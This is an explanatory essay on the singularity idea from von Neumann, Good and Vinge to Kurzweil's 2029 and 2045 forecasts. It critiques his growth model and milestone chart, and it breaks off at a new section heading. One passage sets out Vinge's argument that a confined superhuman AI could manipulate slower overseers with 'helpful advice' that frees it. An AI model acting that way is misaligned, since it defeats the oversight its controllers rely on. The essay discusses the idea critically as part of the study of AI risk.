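# The technological singularity from Vinge to Kurzweil, and whether copying the brain is the fastest route to human-level AI

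## What does "the technological singularity" mean, and where did the term come from?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change so fast, or so strangely, that people living before it cannot foresee what comes after. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its modern form in a 1983 magazine column and a 1993 talk. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, later predicted that it would happen in 2045 and brought the idea to a far larger readership. He also argued that the best way to develop the software of intelligence was to study the human brain closely enough to work out its methods.

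In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as with 1/x at x = 0. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give an infinite density and the known laws stop giving answers. Writers on technology borrowed the idea of a point beyond which the known rules fail.

### From von Neumann to the intelligence explosion

The first person known to have spoken of a singularity in human history was John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing. The record is one sentence in a memoir that his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, published a year after von Neumann's death. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity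 in the history of the race", past which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Ulam was paraphrasing, and he gave neither a date nor a mechanism. The sentence comes straight after a remark of von Neumann's that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science, so the context is a worry about what a civilisation will go on valuing. Ulam did not mention thinking machines there.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, brought machines into the idea. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report on early artificial neural networks, Good (1959) wrote that a capable enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought it might end in a Utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

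The version that later writers quote came six years afterwards, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

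Much of this follows from the definition alone, since a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats everyone at designing machines. The definition does not settle how large each further step would be. If every improvement is harder to find than the one before, progress could slow down instead of exploding. The definition also does not settle how to build the first ultraintelligent machine, and Good had only a rough guess. The British scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He also thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century, which it did not.

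### Vinge's argument

Vinge said in an interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He then wrote a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists it as his first attempt at the subject in print. In the column, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole.

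Vinge came to this idea partly through a problem he faced as a novelist. A writer who takes the idea seriously cannot realistically extrapolate to an interstellar future, because minds smarter than the writer's will have shaped it. He wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

The full argument came in March 1993, at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored together with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, began with four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

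- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, along with the people using them, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge saw the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since if one failed, the others would remain open. But the routes are less independent than they look, because a long stall in computer hardware would have hurt all four. He noted that the first three depend largely on better hardware, and in comments from 2003 that he added to a later reprint, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he conceded that the biological route also depends on it indirectly.

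Vinge also based his dates on hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. From that trend he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. A fellow writer, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making thirty-year predictions for three decades, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought that range was reasonable.

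Vinge knew that the step from hardware to intelligence was the weak one in his argument. He reported that at a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's raw power, and most thought parity was ten to forty years away. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally assume, in which case the machines could have been short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge expected that even after hardware matched the brain, developing the software would involve false starts and experimentation, so the singularity would come only once machines were substantially more powerful than brains.

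Vinge used an analogy with evolution to explain why progress would then speed up. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each change by letting creatures live or die with it. People can run "what if" trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster still would open a gap between themselves and people as wide as the one between people and the lower animals. They could also use this ability to create still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale.

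Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson raised a good objection to that argument in a debate on the mailing list of the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He pointed out that the growth of human societies had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains stayed the same speed. Computers had then become vastly faster over the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. Both facts would be surprising if speed of thought set the pace. Hal Finney, a software developer, answered that computers might still have made up too small a share of the world's total thinking to matter, and that their share would come to dominate within a few decades. The reply is reasonable, but it makes Vinge's claim depend on the amount and quality of machine thinking as well as its speed.

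Vinge also held that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that even if every government understood and feared the threat, progress would continue, because each advance in automation brings economic, military and even artistic advantage. A law against such machines would only ensure that someone else got them first. He based this on a general argument about competition and gave no historical example of states trying and failing to hold back a technology.

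The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed restricting a superhuman machine, through physical confinement or built-in rules, so that people could examine its results and use them safely. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being confined to a house, with only limited communication with masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters. Over years of their own time, he argued, anyone could come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly less able than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour.

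In the house analogy, the prisoner's main advantage is time. The analogy assumes that the masters would act on advice they do not understand, and that some piece of advice would free the prisoner. Masters who asked only narrow questions and threw away most of the answers would be harder to fool, but they would also get less out of the prisoner. The case against confinement therefore rests on competition.

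Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weak superhumanity", but he was mainly interested in "strong superhumanity", which would differ from human thought as human thought differs from a dog's. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would probably not arrive at any human insight.

Vinge did not think any of this was certain. In 1993 he wrote that hardware performance might level off and nothing might ever "wake up". Ten years later he thought he had missed the best argument against his view, which was that people might build powerful enough hardware but never learn to organise the parts, because software on that scale would be too hard for them to write. He advised watching progress with large software projects and progress in applying biological models to massively parallel computers.

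### How Vinge's idea differs from its ancestors

Vinge cited von Neumann and Good as forerunners but distinguished his idea from both of theirs. He thought von Neumann had meant ordinary progress carried very far. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was superhuman intelligence, without which the world would get only a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. In an interview quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he granted that he and von Neumann shared the idea of an unknowable future, but said that in his version the cause was technology creating something smarter than humans.

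Good, by contrast, had described the right cause, but Vinge thought he had stopped short of its most disturbing consequence, that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. This is a little unfair to Good, who had written about extermination in 1959 and a redundant human race in 1965. They differed mainly in emphasis. Good wanted the machine built soon and thought human survival depended on it, while Vinge told his NASA audience that he would feel more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

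Vinge's claims about how unknowable the future would be varied in strength. He told *Wired* magazine in 1995, in a passage archived by Elon University, that things would be "completely unknowable" past the singularity. In a 1998 debate conducted by Finney and colleagues, he made a weaker claim that is easier to defend: superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome if technical progress continues, and the progress that follows would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Finney had already argued against the absolute version, using the common comparison of people with insects. He argued that a butterfly knows nothing of human society but can still predict that people may be dangerous, which is the one thing about them that matters to it. People might likewise foresee some simple things about minds far beyond their own.

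### Kurzweil's change of meaning

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. This definition is closer to von Neumann's usage than Vinge's was, because it is based on the pace of change rather than on a new kind of mind. It rests on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, his claim that technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next.

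Kurzweil presented von Neumann as having seen the same thing, and took the remark to mean that human progress is exponential. But Ulam wrote of acceleration, which need not be exponential, and Kurzweil's quotation replaced Ulam's mention of changes in the mode of human life with an ellipsis.

Kurzweil made his main point about exponential growth with a parable. A lake owner sees lily pads covering less than one per cent of the water and goes on holiday. The pads double in number every few days, and after seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Similarly, Kurzweil expected technology's growth rates to become so steep before the middle of this century that they would look "essentially vertical". He added that the rates would remain finite, and that history would appear to rupture from the perspective of unenhanced biological humans.

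The writer Kevin Kelly objected that if growth is exponential, a singularity in the mathematical sense is an illusion, as any chart of exponential growth will show. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) agreed that an exponential curve is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but argued that later doublings matter more. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000 in a year, a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, the step from 10 million to 20 million looked the same on a chart but had far greater consequences. On this account, the singularity is not a discrete event, and nobody could find it by inspecting the curve.

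Kurzweil also changed the metaphor from the centre of a black hole, which Vinge had used in 1983, to the event horizon, the boundary past which an outside observer cannot see. He wrote that physicists can still infer what lies inside a black hole, and that people can likewise make meaningful statements about the world after the singularity, as he often does in his books.

Kurzweil also changed who crosses the boundary. Vinge feared successors to humanity, while Kurzweil foresaw human thought merging with its technology until no distinction remained between human and machine. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) defines the event by this merger, in which people will connect their brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and multiply their computing power millions of times, around 2045. Kurzweil kept the metaphor because it captures how poorly present minds can grasp such a shift, but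 he added that people will improve their own cognition quickly enough to adapt as it happens. For him, then, the future that Vinge found opaque stays opaque only to those who do not merge. This ambitious prediction depends on the interfaces arriving in step with the machines.

### Three meanings that do not fit together

By the late 1990s people were already using the word to mean too many things. In the exchange among Finney and colleagues, Hanson complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it would be or why they expected it. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean little more than that superhuman minds will bring big changes. People still use the term loosely, and the technology executives who declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun may not all have meant the same thing.

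The most useful classification of ideas about the singularity comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher whose work was supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so people can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive |
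| Event horizon | Minds smarter than people will produce a future different in kind from anything before | Knowing what a smarter mind will do takes a mind at least as smart, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, so ability surges until it meets physical limits |

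Yudkowsky put Kurzweil in the first school, Vinge in the second, and Good and himself in the third. He observed that the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long trend of shrinking transistors and more powerful computers, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Making any such prediction contradicts the strong event-horizon claim. This one also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because progress should no longer follow the old curve once faster minds do the research.

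An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that by 2060 medicine, energy and computing have improved exponentially for two generations. Factories make almost anything for almost nothing, many people live to 130, and a trade learned at twenty is useless by twenty-five. Computers are immensely fast, but none can invent as well as a good engineer, and nobody has found a way to make people cleverer. Anyone who defines the singularity by the pace and depth of change could fairly say that it has arrived. Vinge would have disagreed, because every new idea still starts in a human head. He called such a world a glut of technical riches. There has been no intelligence explosion either. If one machine then designs machines better than any engineer does, and each successor arrives sooner than the last, an intelligence explosion is under way and Vinge's condition is met. The trends that held until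 2060 are then no longer a safe guide to 2061.

The division doesn't fit its own examples perfectly. The strong claim in the second row is closer to what Vinge told *Wired* than to his more careful version from 1998. Kurzweil's forecast was not only about pace, since he expected machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence by a factor of trillions of trillions by the end of the century. Still, the three claims need different evidence. Decades of price and performance data bear on accelerating change, but they are much less relevant to whether intelligence can keep improving itself, and almost irrelevant to whether people could understand the result.

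### Human-level AI and the brain

Most versions of the idea involve first reaching human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Human-level AI falls short of the singularity, but Vinge had little doubt that once people could match human intelligence in a machine, they could exceed it shortly afterwards.

The human brain is the only working example of human-level intelligence. It has tens of billions of neurons, its main signalling cells, which send one another brief electrical pulses. A signal passes from one neuron to the next at a junction called a synapse, and much of learning seems to consist of synapses growing stronger or weaker. Kurzweil puts the number of connections at about one hundred trillion, all operating at once, and notes that each basic operation is several million times slower than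 one in an electronic circuit. A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses that join them.

Researchers can learn from this example in three different ways. *Reverse-engineering* means working out the principles by which the brain operates and building them into a machine. Kurzweil proposed this approach and expected researchers to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred information-processing regions by about 2026. An engineer who did this for hearing would know which calculations the brain performs on sound and could write a program to perform them without imitating any particular cell.

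*Whole brain emulation*, which many writers call uploading, means scanning one particular brain in fine detail and running the copy on a computer. It requires an extremely good scan and a good model of how single neurons behave, but not an understanding of how the whole brain thinks. If it worked, the copy of a pianist would play the piano even if no one could explain how.

*Brain-inspired AI* requires far less than copying the brain. It borrows a general idea from neuroscience but doesn't copy any measured circuit. The main example is the artificial neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections that change in strength as the network learns.

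Good discussed the last two together as early as 1965. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars apiece, might cost a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would put up even a small fraction of the money before seeing the machine, and favored a large artificial neural net that would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does, with connections growing stronger through successful use.

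The route someone pursues also affects what kind of singularity could follow. Vinge remarked in the 1998 discussion among Finney and colleagues that uploading has the advantage of sidestepping most people's arguments that machine intelligence is impossible. But in its most conservative form, uploading would give only weak superhumanity, in which the copies would think faster as their computers improved but stay within the limits of the original brain's design.

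## How did Kurzweil arrive at 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil based both dates on the long-term rise in how much computing power a fixed sum of money can buy. He compared that trend with an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and arrived at 2029 for human-level AI by adding a forecast of when researchers would understand the brain well enough to reproduce its methods. He placed the singularity in 2045 by extending the hardware trend to the year when newly built computers would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains combined.

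### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil set out his theory of the trend in his essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He traced the feedback between generations of tools back to biology, where DNA recorded the results of earlier evolutionary experiments and made later ones faster. In a second feedback loop, people invest more in improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate itself.

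Kurzweil accepted that no single technology improves forever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as the method nears its limits. He expected Moore's law to end this way by 2019, when the features of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. But he argued that a new method then replaces the old one, a change he called a paradigm shift, and that the successive S-curves together form one long exponential.

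Kurzweil's best evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, then relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Steady exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but Kurzweil's points curved upwards. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote. Moore's law covers only the fifth paradigm, so he thought the growth would continue after it ended. He expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth paradigm.

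Kurzweil also applied the law to technology in general. He argued that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure assumes that progress runs throughout each decade at the rate reached only at its end. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 15,000 years. The more serious problem is that overall progress has no unit of measurement, whereas calculations per dollar can be counted.

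### The model

Kurzweil's model has three quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge builds up at a rate proportional to computing power:

V = C1·W

dW/dt = C2·V = C1·C2·W

Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, as savings do under compound interest. This version therefore gives a fixed doubling time, which does not match a record in which doubling times kept shrinking. To fix this, Kurzweil added spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially too. Knowledge then builds up in proportion to N × V. If a collects the constants and k is the growth rate of spending, the equation becomes:

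dW/dt = a·e^(kt)·W

Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge at any moment is a·e^(kt), so the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Adding up that rate over time gives the solution:

W = W₀·exp[(a/k)·(e^(kt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, because the exponent contains another exponential.

The solution printed in the 2001 essay is wrong. It has the form (C3^(C6·t))^(C7·t), which equals C3^(C6·C7·t²) because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents. The growth rate of that curve rises by a fixed amount each year, while the growth rate of a double exponential rises by a fixed percentage. Kurzweil printed a true double exponential in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. There he also considered equations in which knowledge becomes infinite on a definite date, but rejected them because matter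 and energy appear to be finite.

The slip did little harm, because Kurzweil took his dates from a curve that he had fitted to the data, and that curve is a true double exponential:

cps per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

In 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours. In 2000 it is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations per second. In 2023 it is 6 × 4.505 − 11 ≈ 16.03, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to fourteen months in 2000 and eleven months in 2023. A curve of the mistaken kind, with zero growth in 1900 but the same values in 1900 and 2000, would have moved Kurzweil's main hardware dates by only about two years.

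The fitted curve does not agree well with the model meant to explain it. In the model, k is the growth rate of spending on computing. The fitted curve makes k about 1.2 per cent a year, so spending would have grown only 3.4-fold over the whole twentieth century. Yet Kurzweil described the computer industry as growing from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue. The model gives a plausible reason for growth to speed up, but the numbers come from fitting a curve with three adjustable constants to past machines, and the forecast depends on that curve continuing.

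### From dollars to brains

To relate cps to intelligence, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. In the 2001 essay he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections per neuron and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ cps. He took the human race to be ten billion brains, or 2 × 10²⁶ cps. On the fitted curve, $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing around 2023 and the human race's worth around 2049. One cent buys the same amounts around 2037 and 2059.

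The 2005 book uses 10¹⁶ cps instead, because Kurzweil thinks a machine needs to reproduce only what each brain region does, not the behaviour of every neuron. He estimates that simulating the complex behaviour of each neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹ cps. Other researchers have arrived at very different figures, but Kurzweil argues that an error in the brain figure hardly matters when computing power doubles every year. On the fitted curve, $1,000 buys 10¹⁹ cps around 2031, so a thousandfold underestimate delays the date by less than nine years.

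That robustness depends entirely on the doubling time. If price-performance doubled only every two years, the same error would cost twenty.

Kurzweil also made a favourable assumption about what counts as a calculation. From 2000 onwards, his projections are based on the simple operations of neural networks, which he thought were at least a hundred times cheaper than those of ordinary processors. He estimated that this brought his dates forward by about six years.

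### Why 2029?

Human-level AI needed both hardware and software, and Kurzweil expected the hardware to come first. He predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010. In a Q&A about his 2005 book, he said $1,000 would buy the same computing power in 2020, three years earlier than the fitted curve implied. In the book, he justifies the earlier date by citing specialised chips and the use of idle computers on the internet.

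Kurzweil expected the software to take about a decade longer than the hardware. He forecast effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, he expected computers to pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse in text so well that judges cannot tell it from a person.

*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, gives the clearest reconstruction of the reasoning behind the software date. Kurzweil argued that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling each year, that databases of brain data were doubling about as fast, and that working models followed soon after the data. He said researchers had already modelled a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. If several hundred means 300, the number modelled had to double fewer than four times in two decades, or once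 every five or six years, to cover them all.

That count makes the forecast look modest partly because it treats all brain regions as equally difficult, when researchers may well have begun with the ones that were easiest to measure. It also assumes that a set of good regional models would add up to a mind. Both assumptions are judgements about neuroscience, and the fitted curve provides no evidence about either. Kurzweil also changed what he expected by 2029. In Big Think's *Ray Kurzweil Explains the Coming Singularity*, he gave that year as the date for completing the reverse-engineering of the brain, which the book had placed a few years earlier. He was still confident enough in the Turing test date to bet on it.

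### Why 2045?

Kurzweil's reasoning for 2045 takes up about a page of the book. The table sorts its steps by what supports them.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ cps | Extrapolated trend |
| The world spends $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, up from over $100 billion | Judgement, which Kurzweil called conservative |
| Each year's new computers therefore add at least 10²⁶ cps | Arithmetic |
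| All human brains together also come to about 10²⁶ cps | Arithmetic, using his brain figure |
| By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ cps | Extrapolated trend |
| Each year's new computers then have a billion times the power of all human brains | Arithmetic |
| Matching humanity's computing power is not yet a singularity, but exceeding it a billionfold is | Judgement |

The last step, choosing how far machines must exceed humanity, determines the date. Kurzweil held that machine computing would match human brains in the early 2030s, but that this would not yet be a profound enough expansion of intelligence. AI Impacts could find no reason why events in the mid-2040s would transform society but those in the early 2030s would not, and suggested that his billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper bound. On the fitted curve, with spending held at $1 trillion a year, the new machines exceed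 humanity a thousandfold around 2034, a millionfold around 2042 and a billionfold around 2049.

The book's curve therefore reaches 10²⁶ cps per $1,000 a few years later than the "mid-2040s" given in the main text, and *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* also gives 2049 for that level. In 2045 the curve gives only about 2.4 × 10²⁴ cps, which would make that year's machines 24 million times as powerful as humanity. The two trend steps in the table also require faster growth than the curve shows. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ in about thirteen years means doubling about every five months, while the curve's doubling time in those years is eight to ten months.

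Four years is a small error in a forecast made forty years ahead, and 24 million is still an enormous multiple. The mismatch matters mainly because the date looks more exact than the reasoning behind it justifies. AI Impacts also noticed that Kurzweil compared the computers built in one year with all living brains, when he should have counted all computers in use. This changes little, because computers last only a few years.

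Kurzweil was still using the chart as his main evidence long afterwards. In an interview carried by the NZ Herald, he pointed to a line plotting 85 years of growth in computing power per dollar and said it showed why the singularity was only 20 years away.

### Who picked the milestones?

Kurzweil opened *The Singularity Is Near* with a history that begins long before computing. His "Countdown to Singularity" chart plots the time since each major event in biology and technology against the time to the next event, both on logarithmic scales. The gap shrinks from two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil read as continual acceleration.

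Kurzweil anticipated the objection that he chose events to fit the line. He argued that the line does not depend on his choices, because he found the same trend, with more scatter, when he plotted fifteen lists of key events from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan.

Theodore Modis, the physicist and forecaster who had gathered those lists, was not persuaded. He wrote that all the data came from two of his own articles. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explained that he had collected fourteen lists but had not managed to make them all independent. One came without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. The other lists had heavily influenced both. Only Sagan's list gave dates for the whole span from the big bang to the internet. Kurzweil's fifteenth list was Modis's average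 of thirteen of the others.

Even fifteen independent lists would not have settled the matter, because people tend to remember recent events in finer detail. Suppose a historian names turning points a billion years ago, a hundred million years ago, ten million years ago, and so on down to ten years ago. The gaps between them shrink tenfold each time, and the chart shows a perfectly straight line. The historian could have made a list with the same spacing in any century. Averaging many lists removes each compiler's quirks but keeps any bias they share.

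This is a serious objection to the claim that all of evolution obeys one law of acceleration. It weakens the case for 2029 and 2045 much less, because Kurzweil did not use the milestones to calculate either date.

Modis has since used the milestones to argue against Kurzweil. In an update to his 2002 article, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he pointed out that an exponential trend predicted new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none. An S-curve fitted to the same data puts the next one around 2033. But his test shares the weakness he found in the data, because somebody has to decide what counts as a milestone. Another compiler might have counted the smartphone.

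### Will the curve continue?

Modis's broader complaint was that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Natural growth follows a logistic curve, in which the growth rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much room remains:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Far below the ceiling, this curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated that the two differ by 15 per cent only when growth has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling. A good exponential fit to past data therefore cannot show that a ceiling is far away. The correlation coefficients Kurzweil printed on his charts cannot show this either, because data on a steep line and data on a nearly flat one can both be perfectly correlated. Modis also had a different explanation for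 the double exponential. If processor performance and processor cost each follow an S-curve, dividing one by the other can produce faster-than-exponential growth for a while.

Kurzweil had already agreed that each individual technology follows an S-curve, but argued that new paradigms take over and that the limits on computing as a whole are far off. Using physicists' estimates, he put the practical limit for a one-kilogram computer at 10⁴² operations per second or more. Modis replied that successive S-curves together form a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

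Kurzweil and Modis therefore both expected a ceiling but disagreed about its height. Kurzweil takes his upper limit from physics, but a physical limit does not show that engineers can keep approaching it at falling prices. Modis estimated the ceiling from what Kurzweil calls "the knee of the curve", the point where exponential growth starts to look explosive. He judged that the knee had come at between 3 and 28 per cent of the ceiling for world population, American oil production and Moore's law. Growth after any knee should therefore be less than a hundredfold.

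That estimate is weak because it depends on locating the knee of the curve, and a smooth exponential has no knee, as Modis pointed out in the same review. Yet he placed the knee in 2045 to estimate a ceiling for supercomputers and in the present to estimate one for milestones. He was right that the trend must eventually bend, but he had no reliable way to say when. By his own account, the S-curve fitted the milestones only slightly better than the exponential, and there were too many uncertainties to take either fit seriously.

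The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected on different grounds in a review called *The Singularity Is Far*. He thought Kurzweil knew that exponentials end. He summarised the argument as two claims, that civilisation goes through exponential explosions and that the timescale of those explosions is itself shrinking exponentially. Anyone who accepts both might expect a singularity, and the first alone would have spectacular consequences over a century. Aaronson doubted that the trends would continue. Kurzweil saw steady progress with occasional interruptions such as the Great Depression, while Aaronson saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" that war or environmental collapse could undo. He added that progress in transport and energy seemed to have slowed.

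Kurzweil replied to such doubts that the overall trend is steadier than the individual events that produce it. In his questions and answers, he compared technology to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the behaviour of the whole is highly predictable. Computing's continued progress through two world wars and a depression gives this argument some support. But a gas contains an immense number of molecules under fixed laws, while computing has depended on a modest number of firms and governments, which one war could disrupt all at once. The unbroken trend of the past century is therefore decent evidence about the next decade but much weaker evidence about the next four decades.

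Aaronson also said that if he had to guess "at gunpoint", he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia. This was partly because the progress he had seen during his own time in AI research, though exciting, still seemed very far from the goal. AI's progress since then has made that guess very hard to defend.

### Speed is not intelligence

Kurzweil accepted that a fast computer is not intelligent without suitable software. In the 2001 essay he called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and in later answers he said that the controversy had moved from hardware to algorithms. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he also called software the more controversial part. He proposed taking the software from the brain, and he expected understanding of the brain to improve exponentially, like computing.

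Kurzweil's favourite precedent was the Human Genome Project. In 1990, researchers had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and critics expected the rest to take a century or more. But if the pace doubles every year, the whole job takes between thirteen and fourteen years, and the project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule. The calculation works because everyone knew how long the genome was and how fast the machines could read it.

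No one knows how much work it will take to understand the brain, and no one has measured how fast that work is progressing. Scanning resolution and database size can be measured, but they are inputs to understanding. Doubling the data might double what researchers understand, or add only a little if each discovery is harder than the last, as critics later argued in describing a "complexity brake". AI Impacts made the related point that Kurzweil argued software would develop fast but never measured its progress in years or compared it with the progress of hardware. His argument therefore does not establish that the software would be ready by 2029.

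In a comment under *The Singularity Is Far*, Yudkowsky argued that timescales which depend on fundamental research breakthroughs are very hard to predict, and that Moore's law is useless for predicting when AI will arrive. He thought this counted against Aaronson as well as Kurzweil. He said that a problem feels hard to anyone who doesn't know how to solve it, and that Aaronson was mistaking that feeling for knowledge that the solution was far away.

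## Does accelerating progress lead to a singularity?

Accelerating progress leads to a mathematical singularity only under one kind of growth law, in which a quantity's growth rate rises because the quantity itself has grown. Kurzweil's own curve for computing power does not follow such a law. Many people who now expect an intelligence explosion therefore argue instead that AI research could come to follow one once AI systems do most of the research. Researchers have begun trying to measure whether that is true.

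### Three kinds of growth

Let W stand for whatever is growing, such as knowledge or computing power. Under exponential growth, dW/dt = a·W, W is finite at every date. The same is true of the double exponential that Kurzweil fitted to computing, although its growth rate rises as time passes. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate depends on W itself:

dW/dt = a·W^(1+ε)

Here ε is a positive number that sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. The solution is:

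W(t) = W₀ / (1 − a·ε·W₀^ε·t)^(1/ε)

The bracket shrinks to zero, and W becomes infinite, at t = 1/(a·ε·W₀^ε).

If a is 0.02 per year and W starts at 1, growth begins at 2 per cent a year. If ε is 1, W becomes infinite after 1/0.02 = 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 50 years. If ε is 0.1, each doubling takes only about 7 per cent less time than the one before, and W becomes infinite after 500 years.

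| Years elapsed | Exponential | Hyperbolic, ε = 0.1 | Hyperbolic, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 50 |
| 250 | 148 | 1,024 | (infinite at year 50) |
| 450 | 8,100 | 10 billion | (infinite at year 50) |

For the first half-century, the exponential and the weaker hyperbola are almost the same, so they would be hard to tell apart in noisy data, although only the hyperbola has a singularity. Since no real quantity can become infinite, a hyperbolic law must stop being true before the date of its singularity. The equation doesn't show when that will happen or what will follow.

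### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

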